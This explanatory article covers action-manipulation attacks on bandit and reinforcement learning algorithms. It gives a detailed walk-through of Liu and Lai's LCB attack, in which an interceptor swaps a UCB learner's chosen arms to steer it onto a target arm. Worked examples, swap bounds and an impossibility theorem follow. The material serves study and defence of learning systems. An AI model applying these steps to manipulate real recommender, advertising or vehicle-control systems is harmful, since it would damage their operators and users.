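# Action-manipulation attacks on bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms

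## The bandit problem and what happens when the chosen arm is swapped

An action-manipulation attack misleads an algorithm that learns by trial and error. When the algorithm picks one of several options, an attacker positioned between it and the outside world substitutes another. The algorithm then records the substitute's result, which the attacker does not alter, as the result of its own pick. Well-timed substitutions can make the algorithm settle on the attacker's preferred option, even a poor one. Research on these attacks began with bandit algorithms, which handle the simplest version of learning by trial and error, and then moved on to reinforcement learning, where each choice also affects the next situation.

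### Arms, rewards and regret

"One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the casino scene that gave the field its name, in which a player facing many slot machines must repeatedly choose which one to play next. The first paper on the problem, which Thompson published in 1933, was about medicine. In a clinical trial, a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient while the evidence on all the treatments is still coming in.

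Most current uses of bandit algorithms are online. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts the clicks. Sites can choose advertisements, prices and search results in the same way. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, list Uber, the payments company Adyen and Expedia among the firms documented as using one recent family of bandit methods.

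The standard version, the stochastic bandit, has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each arm i gives random rewards from a fixed probability distribution with mean μᵢ. The learner, meaning the bandit algorithm, starts with no information about these means. In each round it chooses one arm and receives one reward from that arm's distribution, but does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. Similarly, the doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment given, but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

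The learner has to spend some rounds on exploration, trying arms to learn their rewards, and the rest on exploitation, choosing the arm with the best average reward so far. Foster and Rakhlin use a small example to show what goes wrong without exploration. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A "greedy" learner tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, its single try of arm 2 gives 0. The averages are then 1/2 and 0, so the learner never tries arm 2 again and cannot discover its mistake. In every later round, it earns 1/4 less on average than it would by choosing arm 2.

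Regret measures this kind of loss. Write μ* for the highest mean among the arms, and call Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ the gap of arm i. If Nᵢ(T) is the number of rounds in which the learner chose arm i, then

regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ · Nᵢ(T).

Each choice of an inferior arm adds that arm's gap to the regret. In the unlucky case, the greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to T, the worst possible rate. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round, regret divided by T, goes to zero as T grows. With a fixed set of arms, this can happen only if the share of rounds in which the learner chooses inferior arms also goes to zero.

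### The UCB rule

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB for short, is among the most popular ways of getting there, and most of the theory of action-manipulation attacks on bandits started from it. The learner keeps an average for each arm, its empirical mean:

μ̂ᵢ(t) = (sum of the rewards recorded under arm i up to round t) / Nᵢ(t).

It first chooses every arm once. After that, in round t, it chooses the arm for which

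μ̂ᵢ(t−1) + 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ(t−1))

is largest. Here σ is the noise level of the rewards, roughly their standard deviation, and the analysis takes it as known. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With σ = 0.1 and t = 1,000, an arm with 10 choices behind it gets a bonus of about 0.25, and an arm with 900 choices gets about 0.03. An arm that the learner has neglected therefore climbs in the ranking until the learner tries it again, and a bad first draw cannot shut it out for good. The constant 3 comes from Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, who obtained it by fixing a free parameter in a more general rule that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi had analysed.

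That analysis also shows why UCB rarely chooses inferior arms. With very high probability, each average lies within one bonus of the true mean. The learner can then choose an inferior arm i only while twice that arm's bonus exceeds its gap. Solving 6σ√(log T / N) > Δᵢ for N gives fewer than 36σ² log T / Δᵢ² choices, a bound that grows only logarithmically with T.

Suppose the arms A, B and C have means 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, with noise σ = 0.1, and the learner plays a million rounds. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8. Arm B has a gap of 0.3, so the formula limits it to 4 × 13.8 choices, which rounds up to 56. Arm C has a gap of 0.6 and is chosen at most 14 times. The learner chooses A in the remaining rounds, more than 999,900, and its total expected regret is at most about 25.

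### One attacked round

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) introduced the model in which an attacker interferes with the learner's choices. Earlier work had studied reward poisoning, in which the attacker changes the reward that the learner sees. In 2018, Jun and colleagues showed that such an attacker can steer a UCB learner while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

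A round under an action-manipulation attack runs as follows:

1. The learner applies its rule to its records and chooses an arm, aₜ.
2. The attacker sees aₜ and either replaces it with another arm or lets it through. Call the arm that comes out of this step ãₜ, the played arm.
3. The world draws a reward rₜ from the distribution of ãₜ.
4. The learner and the attacker both see rₜ.
5. The learner files rₜ under aₜ, the chosen arm, and updates that arm's average.

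A swap occurs in any round where ãₜ differs from aₜ, and the damage happens in step 5. Liu and Lai first presented the attack in the conference paper *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, where they explicitly assume that the learner has no information about the attacker. The learner therefore keeps computing its averages as if each reward came from the arm it chose.

In the journal version of the 2020 paper, Liu and Lai point out that industrial bandit systems usually spread the work over a network, with one part choosing the arm, another collecting the reward and a third updating the learner. An attacker who can intercept the data packets between these parts can change the choice in transit. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, where an attacker could tamper with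 the signal that sets the brake force. It also renamed the attack "action poisoning", a name used in more recent papers, including *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

The learner and the attacker end up with different records of the same rewards. In the basic setting, both know σ but neither knows the true means. The attacker sees both aₜ and ãₜ and can sort the rewards by played arm, so the attacker's averages converge to the true means, while the learner's converge to a mixture. If an attacker lets half the choices of A through and plays C for the other half, the learner's average for A approaches 0.5, the midpoint of the two arms' true means, 0.8 and 0.2. Liu and Lai call this difference the "information gap" that makes the attack possible. Unlike a reward poisoner, the attacker can change only which arm is played, not the reward that arm gives, so no average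 in the learner's record can settle below the true mean of the worst arm or above that of the best.

The attacker wants the learner to choose one particular arm, the target arm, in almost every round, and wants to swap the learner's choice in very few rounds. The attack loss is the number of rounds in which the learner chooses any other arm. The attack cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker swaps the arm, so that ãₜ ≠ aₜ. An attack is successful if both grow more slowly than T.

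How hard the attack is depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the true mean rewards and, in reinforcement learning, how the environment moves from one state to the next. A black-box attacker sees only the learner's choices, the rewards and any states. Some definitions also consider whether the attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs. Under those definitions, the 2020 attack falls between the two categories, because the attacker does not know the mean rewards but Liu and Lai designed the attack for a learner that runs UCB.

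### Three arms under attack

In the earlier example, arms A, B and C have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose B. A white-box attacker knows that C is the worst arm, so it can play C whenever the learner chooses A and leave the learner's other choices unchanged.

All the rewards that the learner records for A now come from C, so its averages converge to 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. The environment generated all these rewards normally, but those recorded for A are credited to the wrong arm. A test for implausible values would find nothing, because they look exactly like the rewards of an arm with a mean of 0.2.

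From the learner's side this is a perfectly normal bandit problem in which B happens to be the best arm, with a gap of 0.3 to each of the others. The guarantee for UCB therefore still holds, and it now works for the attacker. The formula from the last section but one allows at most about 56 choices of A and 56 of C in a million rounds. The expected numbers of choices compare like this:

| Arm | True mean | Mean in the attacked record | Choices without attack | Choices under attack |
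|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | at least 999,930 | at most 56 |
| B (target) | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 56 | at least 999,888 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | at most 14 | at most 56 |

The attacker swaps only when the learner chooses A, so the expected number of swaps is at most 56, and the expected loss is at most 112 rounds. Compared with always playing A, the learner gives up a reward of 0.3 in nearly every round, or about 300,000 over the million rounds. Without the attack, its regret would have been at most 25.

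The same reasoning applies to any learner with sublinear regret, because such a learner must eventually choose almost only the arm that looks best in its records. A better learner drops A sooner, so the attacker has to make fewer swaps. A learner that kept choosing arms at random would be much harder to steer, but it would also be of little use.

If the attacker turned every choice into B instead of sending A to C, B would be played in every round, but all three averages would converge to 0.5. The learner would keep dividing its choices roughly evenly among the arms, and the attacker would have to swap in about two rounds out of three for as long as the learner ran. The attack loss therefore counts the arms the learner chooses, not the arms that are played, because the attacker wants the learner to choose B on its own. The rule in the example achieves this because there is an arm worse than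 B to swap to and the attacker knows which one it is. An attacker without that knowledge has to work out the worst arm from the rewards as they come in.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a state, which describes the learner's situation and changes as the learner acts. The learner works through n episodes of H steps each, so T = nH. At every step it observes the current state and chooses an action, then receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected total reward from there to the end of the episode if the learner follows that policy. The Q-value of an action is the same total when the learner takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose one action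 gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with no further reward, while another gives 0 and leads to a state where the policy collects 3. Their Q-values are 1 and 3, so the second action is better. Regret is the difference in value between the best policy and the policies the learner followed, added up over the episodes. A bandit is the special case with a single state and one step per episode. With more than one state, a swap changes the next state as well as the reward, and the learner attributes both to the action it chose. The attacker has a target policy instead of a target arm, the cost is the number of steps with a swap, and the loss is the number of steps at which the learner's choice differs from the target policy.

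## How an attacker steers UCB without knowing the rewards

The white-box attacker in the three-arm example knew that C was the worst arm and played it whenever the learner chose A. Liu and Lai call this the oracle attack. In general, the attacker leaves the learner's choice alone when it is the target arm and replaces any other choice with the worst arm. This works for any target except the worst arm itself. If the learner's regret grows logarithmically with T, the number of swaps also grows only logarithmically.

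The term "oracle attack" comes from Jun and colleagues, who described one for reward poisoning. Their attacker knows every arm's mean reward and subtracts just enough from each non-target reward to bring that arm's mean slightly below the target's. This requires knowing how far each arm is ahead of the target, whereas an attacker who swaps arms only needs to know which arm is worst.

The attacker could use any arm worse than the target, but the learner may take longer to drop the other arms if the substitute's mean is closer to the target's. Suppose the example had a fourth arm, D, with mean 0.4, and the attacker played D instead of C. The learner would then observe a gap of 0.1 between the target B and the other arms, instead of 0.3 with C. Because the UCB bound depends on the square of the gap, the learner could choose A about 500 times in a million rounds before dropping it, compared with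 56 times when the attacker plays C.

Jun and colleagues call their oracle attack impractical because an attacker almost never knows the arms' mean rewards, and Liu and Lai say the same of theirs. A news site, for example, runs a bandit algorithm because nobody can tell in advance which headline will get the most clicks, and an outsider who intercepts its traffic doesn't know at first either. But the attacker can learn during the attack, because it sees every reward the learner sees and also knows which arm produced it.

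### Two averages for every arm

The attacker keeps its own average for each arm, alongside the learner's, and groups the rewards by the arm played:

μ̃ᵢ(t) = (sum of rₛ over the rounds s ≤ t with ãₛ = i) / Ñᵢ(t),

where ãₛ is the arm played in round s and Ñᵢ(t) counts the rounds in which arm i was really played. Unlike the learner's average, this one contains only arm i's own rewards. So each swap misleads the learner and, at the same time, gives the attacker one more honest sample of the arm it suspects of being the worst.

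An attacker that always plays the arm with the lowest average so far can fail for the same reason that the greedy learner failed in the example with two arms. Suppose the noise is raised to σ = 0.3 and C, whose true mean is 0.2, gives 0.55 on its first try. With normally distributed noise, a first reward above 0.5 has a probability of about 16%. B's average is close to 0.5, so the attacker mistakes B for the worst arm and plays it in place of both A and C. Unless B's average rises above 0.55, the attacker never plays C again, so it never corrects the mistake. All three of the learner's averages drift to 0.5, and the attacker has to keep swapping in about two rounds out of three.

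### The LCB attack

Liu and Lai's remedy is UCB turned upside down. The learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each average and takes the largest result. The attacker subtracts an uncertainty margin from each of its own averages and takes the smallest, which is the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound, or LCB. The attack runs as follows:

1. In the first K rounds, the learner tries every arm once. The attacker does not interfere, and so gets one genuine reward from each arm.
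2. From then on, whenever the learner chooses the target arm, the attacker lets it through.
3. Whenever the learner chooses any other arm, the attacker plays the arm i for which μ̃ᵢ(t−1) − CB(Ñᵢ(t−1)) is smallest.

The margin for an arm with N true plays is

CB(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN² / (3δ)) ).

Jun and colleagues used the same margin for reward poisoning. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of N rewards misses the true mean by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Nη²/(2σ²)). Setting this bound equal to 6δ/(π²KN²) and solving for η gives CB(N). The factor 6/π² is there because 1/N² summed over all N is π²/6, so the bounds for every N and all K arms add up to exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the attacker can be at least 95% sure that all of its averages always stay within the margin of the true means.

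The margin shrinks with each play of an arm and, unlike the learner's bonus, does not grow with the round number. An arm's LCB therefore stays the same while the attacker leaves it alone, whereas the LCB of the arm the attacker is playing tends to climb towards that arm's mean. If it rises above the LCB of a neglected arm, the attacker tries the neglected arm again. In the unlucky case with σ = 0.3, C's LCB is about −0.43 after its first reward of 0.55. If B's average is 0.5, B's LCB is about −0.48 after one play and −0.28 after two, so the attacker goes back to C after B's second play.

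### The first thirteen rounds

The original example has means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B as the target, and is small enough to work through by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every reward equals the mean of the arm that produced it.

After three rounds, each arm has one recorded reward, and the margin CB(1) is 0.325. The attacker's LCBs are 0.475 for A, 0.175 for B and −0.125 for C, so C already looks worst. The table gives the learner's scores (average plus bonus) in the key rounds. A and B tie in round 6, where we assume the learner picks A.

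| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen | Played | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.153 | 0.853 | 0.553 | A | C | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.881 | 0.581 | B | B | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.602 | A | C | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.642 | 0.796 | 0.619 | B | B | 0.5 |
| 13 | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.680 | C | C | 0.2 |

In rounds 8 to 12, the learner chooses B every time. Two swaps have been enough to pull its average for A down from 0.8 to 0.4, below B's 0.5. The two sets of records after round 13 look like this:

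| Arm | Learner's count | Learner's average | Attacker's count | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |

The learner still returns to A and C occasionally, because its bonus for an arm it has not chosen recently grows with log t. Each time it chooses A, the attacker plays C instead, and A's average moves a little closer to 0.2.

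In round 13, the learner chose C and the attacker's rule also picked C, so no swap occurred. The opening rounds involve no swaps either. Over the thirteen rounds, the learner chose a non-target arm five times, but the attacker swapped only twice. Liu and Lai simplify the analysis by using the number of non-target choices as the attack cost, which is an upper bound on the number of swaps.

### When the attacker picks the wrong arm

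Real rewards are noisy, and the attacker will sometimes play an arm that is not the worst. Liu and Lai's proof limits how often this can happen, and the argument is short. Suppose that all the attacker's averages are within their margins, which holds with probability above 1 − δ, and that the attacker plays some arm j although arm w is the worst. Then:

- The LCB of w lies below its true mean μ_w, because its average exceeds μ_w by less than one margin.
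- The LCB of j lies above μⱼ − 2·CB(Ñⱼ), because its average falls short of μⱼ by less than one margin and the rule subtracts another.
- The attacker played j, so j's LCB was no higher than w's.

Together these give μⱼ − 2·CB(Ñⱼ) < μ_w, or

CB(Ñⱼ) > (μⱼ − μ_w) / 2.

The attacker can therefore mistake an arm for the worst only while that arm's margin exceeds half its gap to the worst arm. In the example, A's gap to C is 0.6, so its threshold is 0.3. A's margin is 0.325 after one true play and 0.258 after two, so the attacker can rule out A after two plays. B's gap to C is 0.3, so its threshold is 0.15. B's margin is 0.154 after eight plays and 0.147 after nine, so the attacker can rule out B after nine.

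Those are worst cases. The attacker could play A by mistake only if A's first reward were below about 0.525, since C's LCB stays under 0.2 as long as the margins hold. With normal noise, the chance of a reward that low is about 0.3%. The attacker never changes the learner's choice when it is the target, B, so B collects most of its nine plays without a swap.

The attacker's mistakes also affect the learner's averages less over time. Suppose the attacker makes every error that the bound allows, all in rounds when the learner chose A. Before the attacker settles on C, A's record then contains two genuine rewards from A, including the opening one, and eight from B. These ten rewards average 0.56, so A still looks better than B. Two rewards from C bring the average down to 0.5, level with B, and every later choice of A lowers it further. The total error stays fixed while the number of rewards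 grows, so the learner's average for every non-target arm approaches the mean of the worst arm. Liu and Lai use this to derive a bound on the total number of swaps that grows with log T.

### Ten arms and ten million rounds

Liu and Lai tested the attack in simulation on a UCB learner with ten arms, whose mean rewards ran from 1.0 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. The target arm had a mean of 0.2, so only one arm was worse. The rewards were normally distributed with σ = 0.1, and δ was 0.05. Each run lasted ten million rounds, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

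Without an attack, a UCB learner rarely chooses such a target. The target's gap to the best arm is 0.8, and the bound for inferior arms limits it to 10 choices in ten million rounds. Under the LCB attack, the learner chose the target in nearly every round.

This target is difficult for the attacker because its mean is so close to the worst arm's. With ten arms, the half-gap condition requires 130 true plays to tell an arm with mean 0.2 from one with mean 0.1, and 27 plays for the arm with mean 0.3. For each of the two best arms, the single play in the opening rounds is enough. Most of the 130 plays require no manipulation, because they happen when the learner chooses the target itself.

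The small gap has a larger effect on the learner. After the swaps, every non-target arm seems to have a mean of about 0.1, just 0.1 below the target, and the learner needs many tries to reliably detect a difference that small. Setting the learner's bonus for an arm, 3σ√(log T / N), equal to Δ, the target's lead over the worst arm, gives a rough estimate of N ≈ 9σ² log T / Δ² tries. Here that is about 145 tries per arm, and with eight arms to swap away from, about 1,200 swaps in the whole run.

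To see the effect of noise, Liu and Lai repeated the runs with the same ten means at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5. The number of swaps rose with the noise, as the estimate predicts. The estimate grows with the square of σ, giving about 10,400 swaps at 0.3 and 29,000 at 0.5. In the published plot, the number of swaps stays within about 30,000, which is only 0.3% of the rounds.

The number of swaps also grew logarithmically with time, so the attacker makes most of them early. By the same estimate, about 86% of the swaps in a run of ten million rounds occur in the first million.

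In another set of runs, Liu and Lai set the target's lead over the worst arm to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with σ equal to the lead each time. The ten means were unchanged, so the targets must have been the arms with means 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Since the ratio of noise to lead was always 1, the rough estimate gives about 1,200 swaps in all three cases. The measured number of swaps stayed within about 1,500 but rose with the lead, probably because the attacker's own search became harder as the noise went up while the distances between the arms stayed the same.

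The case with σ = 0.9 shows that the attack needs little precision. By the half-gap condition, the attacker would need about 16,800 plays of the arm with mean 0.2 to be sure that it was not the worst, more than ten times the number of swaps it made. The attacker probably never confidently identified the worst arm. That mattered little because the target has a mean of 1.0, so a swap to an arm with mean 0.2 does almost as much damage as a swap to one with mean 0.1. This case is also the least threatening, because the target is the best arm and the learner would have settled on it anyway.

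Liu and Lai compared the LCB attack with the oracle attack in a separate experiment testing MOUCB, a learning algorithm designed to tolerate a limited number of swaps. The experiment used the same ten means, with a target mean of 0.6 and a limit of 2,000 swaps. Although the LCB attack does not know the means in advance, it drew the ordinary UCB learner away from the best arm just as the oracle attack did, and regret grew linearly with time under both. A learner stuck on this target has a regret of 0.4 per round, or about 4 million over the run.

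### What the attacker still has to know

The attacker starts without knowing the arms' mean rewards, but it must know the noise level σ, which sets the width of its margins. If it overestimates σ, it wastes swaps on arms it could already have ruled out. If it underestimates σ, its margins are too narrow, and it risks making the same mistake as an attacker that relies on averages alone.

The swap rule does not use the learner's averages or bonuses, so an attacker could run it against any bandit algorithm, though Liu and Lai proved their guarantee only for UCB. The target must not be the worst arm, because then no swap could make the other arms look worse than the target.

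The attacker can also pursue several targets at once. For example, an advertiser with three advertisements on a site may not care which one the site shows. The attacker then leaves the learner's choice unchanged when it picks any of the three and applies the LCB rule to every other choice, and the learner settles on the best of the three. This attack requires that the worst arm not be among the targets.

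Later attacks kept this method's core idea of replacing unwanted choices with whichever action currently looks worst. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) adapted it to learners that consider the situation in each round. Liu and Lai also extended it to reinforcement learning, where the attacker estimates lower bounds on Q-values. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms* (2024), covers the attack in five settings. The simplest is ordinary bandits, and the most complex include several learners acting at once.

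## How many swaps are needed, and when no small number is enough

In the simulations, the number of swaps grew with the logarithm of T. Liu and Lai also proved that this holds whenever the target is better than the worst arm. The number needed depends mostly on how much better the target is. If the target is the worst arm, a logarithmic number of swaps is not enough against UCB, although the attack is more feasible than Liu and Lai conclude.

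### The learner's own guarantee limits the swaps

Δ denotes the target's mean reward minus the worst arm's. Under the oracle attack, as in the three-arm example, the learner's records look like those of an unattacked bandit in which the target is the best arm and all the others share the lowest mean. Any regret guarantee the learner has for ordinary bandits also applies to this one.

In this apparent bandit, every non-target choice costs Δ. The learner's expected regret is therefore Δ times the expected number of non-target choices. If the guarantee limits the regret over T rounds to R(T), then

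expected number of non-target choices ≤ R(T) / Δ.

The attacker swaps only when the learner makes a non-target choice, so the same bound applies to the swaps.

The loss and cost of the attack are therefore sublinear for any learner with sublinear regret. Liu and Lai formalized the argument in their 2021 paper on reinforcement learning, of which the bandit is the simplest case. They also give a version that holds with high probability instead of on average, which adds a term of the order of the square root of the regret.

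The strength of the bound depends on the learner's regret guarantee. In the ten-arm setting of the simulations, with ten million rounds, σ = 0.1 and a target that leads the worst arm by 0.1, a learner guaranteed only to keep its regret below √(KT) may lose up to 10,000 in reward. The bound therefore allows it 100,000 non-target choices, or 1% of the rounds. UCB has a much better guarantee, and the formula for inferior arms allows it 580 choices of each of the nine non-target arms, or about 5,200 in all. The earlier rough count of 145 choices per arm gives a total of about 1,300. The argument gives no useful bound for a learner whose regret grows in proportion to T, such as the greedy one.

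Against UCB, an attacker who tries to save swaps by letting some of the learner's choices through ends up making more of them. In the three-arm example, with means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and B as the target, suppose the attacker plays C in only three out of four rounds in which the learner chooses A. The learner's average for A then settles at 0.35 instead of 0.2, and B's apparent lead over A shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. The number of times the learner tries A is inversely proportional to the square of this lead, so the learner chooses A four times as often before dropping it. The attacker swaps three-quarters of those choices and so makes three times as many swaps.

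Even swapping every play of A cannot push its average below the worst mean, so UCB always plays A about 9σ² log T / Δ² times before it stops choosing it. Unless the target is already the best arm, the attacker has to swap a good part of those plays. An attacker that leaves the target's own plays alone therefore needs on the order of log T swaps against UCB, and that many is also enough.

### The proof for an attacker that has to search

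The LCB attacker does not initially know which arm is worst, so it replaces A with different arms while it searches. The rewards recorded for A then come from a changing mixture of arms, and a guarantee that assumes fixed reward distributions no longer applies.

In the reinforcement-learning paper, Liu and Lai get around the problem by assuming that the learner has low dynamic regret, which they acknowledge is a stronger condition than low ordinary regret. Dynamic regret compares the learner in every episode with the policy that is best in that episode, even if the rewards change between episodes. Their bound on the number of swaps then has one term that grows with the regret and another, of order log T / Δ², that accounts for the search.

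Liu and Lai do not need this assumption for UCB because they track the averages directly. Their proof starts from the half-gap condition, under which the attacker can mistake an arm for the worst only while that arm's margin exceeds half its lead over the worst arm. This condition holds with probability above 1 − δ.

Write dⱼ for arm j's lead over the worst arm. Solving the condition for the number of plays, and replacing the count inside the logarithm by T, gives at most

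(8σ² / dⱼ²) · log(π²KT² / (3δ))

mistaken plays of arm j. In the ten-arm setting, this is 310 plays for an arm that leads the worst by 0.1 and fewer than four for an arm that leads it by 0.9. Each mistake gives the learner a reward that is too high by dⱼ on average. All the mistakes with arm j can therefore add no more than (8σ² / dⱼ) · log(π²KT² / (3δ)) to the learner's records. Call the sum of these amounts over all the arms S. With ten arms it comes to about 88 units of reward.

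Now consider the learner's average for a non-target arm that it has chosen N times. If every one of those rewards came from the worst arm, the average would be close to the worst mean. The attacker's mistakes lift it by at most S/N. Noise can lift it further, by at most M/√N, where

M = √(2σ²K · log(π²T² / (3δ))).

The factor K appears because the N rewards may come from up to K different arms. Liu and Lai give each arm's group of rewards its own margin and add up the margins, and the total is largest when the groups are the same size. This step also holds with probability above 1 − δ. Both added terms shrink as N grows, so the average falls towards the worst mean.

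What remains is to show that UCB then stops choosing the arm. The attacker never swaps the target's own plays, so the learner's average for the target is honest. It may be too low by chance, but after the first few rounds the bonus more than makes up for the shortfall, so the target's score never falls below its true mean. The learner can therefore prefer the other arm only while

3σ√(log T / N) + M/√N + S/N > Δ.

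The terms on the left are the arm's bonus, the allowance for noise and the leftover effect of the attacker's mistakes. In the ten-arm setting, after about 3,020 choices, these are 0.022, 0.049 and 0.029. They add up to 0.1, so the learner cannot pick the arm again.

Solving the inequality for N and multiplying by the K − 1 non-target arms gives Liu and Lai's Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of swaps is at most

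((K − 1) / (4Δ²)) · (B + √(B² + 4ΔS))², where B = 3σ√(log T) + M.

The run has to last at least (π²K / (3δ))^(2/5) rounds, which is only 14 rounds for ten arms and δ = 0.05.

The formula is hard to read, so Liu and Lai add a corollary that keeps only the orders of magnitude. With q standing for the sum of Δ/dⱼ over all the arms except the worst, the cost is at most of order

(Kσ² log T / Δ²) · (K + q + √(Kq)).

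Here σ²/Δ² measures how hard it is to tell the target from the worst arm. Doubling the noise or halving the target's lead over the worst arm multiplies this factor by four. The K in front counts the arms the learner has to give up, and the K in the bracket comes from the allowance for mixed records, so ten times as many arms can make the bound a hundred times larger. The search for the worst arm enters the bound through q. If the target is the second-worst arm, every ratio Δ/dⱼ is at most 1 and q is less than K. A target far above the worst arm makes q larger, particularly if other arms are so close to the worst that the attacker struggles to tell them apart. With the ten means of the simulation, q is 2.8 for the target with mean 0.2 and 25.5 for the one with mean 1.0.

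### The bound in the ten-arm simulation

For the ten-arm setting, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 27,200 swaps in ten million rounds. That is less than 0.3% of the rounds, but about twenty times the rough figure of 1,300 for the oracle attack. Without its allowances for noise and for the attacker's mistakes, the formula gives exactly the rough figure. Adding the noise allowance raises it to 13,700. The remaining half or so of the bound comes from the mistakes the attacker makes because it doesn't know which arm is worst.

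The simulated attacks stayed far below what the theorem permits:

| Target's lead Δ | Noise σ | Bound from Theorem 1 | Swaps in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 680,000 | up to about 30,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 39,000 | up to about 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 81,000 | up to about 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 110,000 | up to about 1,500 |

Most of this gap seems to come from the method of proof. For instance, the K in the noise allowance can be removed. The noise level is the same for every arm, and the attacker picks the arm before the reward is drawn. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, therefore gives the same margin for a record that mixes rewards from several arms as for a record from one arm. With that margin, the bound for the ten-arm setting drops to about 15,700.

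The proof also overcounts the attacker's mistakes. The attacker has to learn only once that an arm is not the worst, but the proof counts the mistakes made in learning this again for each of the nine non-target arms. If two arms tie for worst, dⱼ is zero for one of them and the bound becomes infinite, even though having two worst arms makes the attack easier. Counting every arm within Δ/2 of the worst as an acceptable substitute would fix this, since such an arm can raise the learner's averages by at most Δ/2.

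The growth with log T is reliable, but the theorem's number for a particular case is an upper bound that real attacks are unlikely to come near. The rough count is a better guide for a defender who wants to know how few swaps could do damage.

### When the target is the worst arm

The results so far require Δ to be positive. Suppose the attacker in the three-arm example wants the learner to choose C, which has the lowest mean, 0.2. The learner's average for any arm can't settle below 0.2, so playing C in place of A and B can at best make the three arms tie. The attacker then has to swap in two rounds out of three.

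At most 56 swaps were enough for a million rounds when B was the target, but 56 swaps last for only 84 rounds when the target is C. The next time the learner chooses A after the swaps run out, it receives A's real reward of about 0.8. This raises A's average from 0.2 to about 0.22 and hardly changes its bonus. A now has the highest score, so the learner chooses it again, and A's average keeps rising until the learner settles on A.

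To keep the learner on C, the attacker has to raise C's own average, which it can do only by playing a better arm when the learner chooses C. The attacker wants the learner to choose C in nearly every round, so if it swaps a fixed share of those choices, the number of swaps grows in proportion to T.

In the extreme case, the attacker plays A whenever the learner chooses C, and C whenever the learner chooses A. Liu and Lai call this the exchange attack in their reinforcement-learning paper. The learner settles on C, but the attacker has to swap in almost every round, and the learner loses almost nothing because A is the arm that gets played. Their later attacks therefore assume that the target is not the worst choice. For contextual bandits, Liu and Lai note that without this assumption the number of swaps could be as high as order T.

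### How strong the impossibility theorem is

Liu and Lai turned this into a theorem about all action-manipulation attacks on UCB, including those by an attacker who knows every mean. The theorem has two versions. In their February 2020 preprint, they state that if the target is the worst arm, an attacker who makes on the order of log T swaps cannot reliably keep the number of non-target choices below order T^c, for any c below 9/(64K).

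The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the exponent c is tiny. With ten arms c is 0.014, and T^0.014 for ten million rounds is about 1.25, so the theorem rules out almost nothing in a run of that length. It separates the worst arm from other targets only if T^c is larger than log T, because the LCB attack achieves a loss of order log T for those other targets. Ignoring constants, T^c overtakes log T near T = 10^187 for ten arms, 10^42 for three and 10^25 for two.

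The exponent comes from the same allowance for mixed records that inflates the bound in Theorem 1. The proof requires the noise in the learner's average for an arm to be smaller than a quarter of the arm's bonus. With the factor K in the noise allowance, this condition holds only if the learner has chosen the arm fewer than about T^(9/(64K)) times. The sharper margin would remove K from the exponent, leaving 9/64, or about 0.14. T^c would then overtake log T at about three billion rounds, whatever the number of arms.

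In the journal version, Liu and Lai changed both the statement and the proof. The exponent is now "α ≤ 1", and under the theorem no attack with a logarithmic number of swaps can make UCB pick the worst arm more than T − O(T^α) times. Read literally, this excludes very little, because the O-notation sets an upper limit on the non-target choices where a lower limit is needed. The proof is clearly meant to show that non-target choices take up a fixed share of all the rounds, which is a much stronger claim than the preprint's.

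The new argument starts from the last round in which the learner chooses the target and has two cases, depending on how often the learner has chosen the best arm by then. If it has chosen the best arm at least a sixteenth as often as the target, non-target choices already make up at least a fixed share of the rounds so far. If it has chosen the best arm less often than that, that arm still has a large bonus, so the target could have outscored it only if the attacker's swaps had noticeably raised the target's average. A logarithmic number of swaps can do this only while the learner has chosen the target at most on the order of √T · log T times.

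In the remaining case, the learner has tried the best arm fairly often, but less than a sixteenth as often as the target. Its average reward for the best arm is then reliable, and log T swaps are too few to hide the difference between the two arms. The learner must have stopped choosing the target early, after at most about (log T)^(64K/9) choices.

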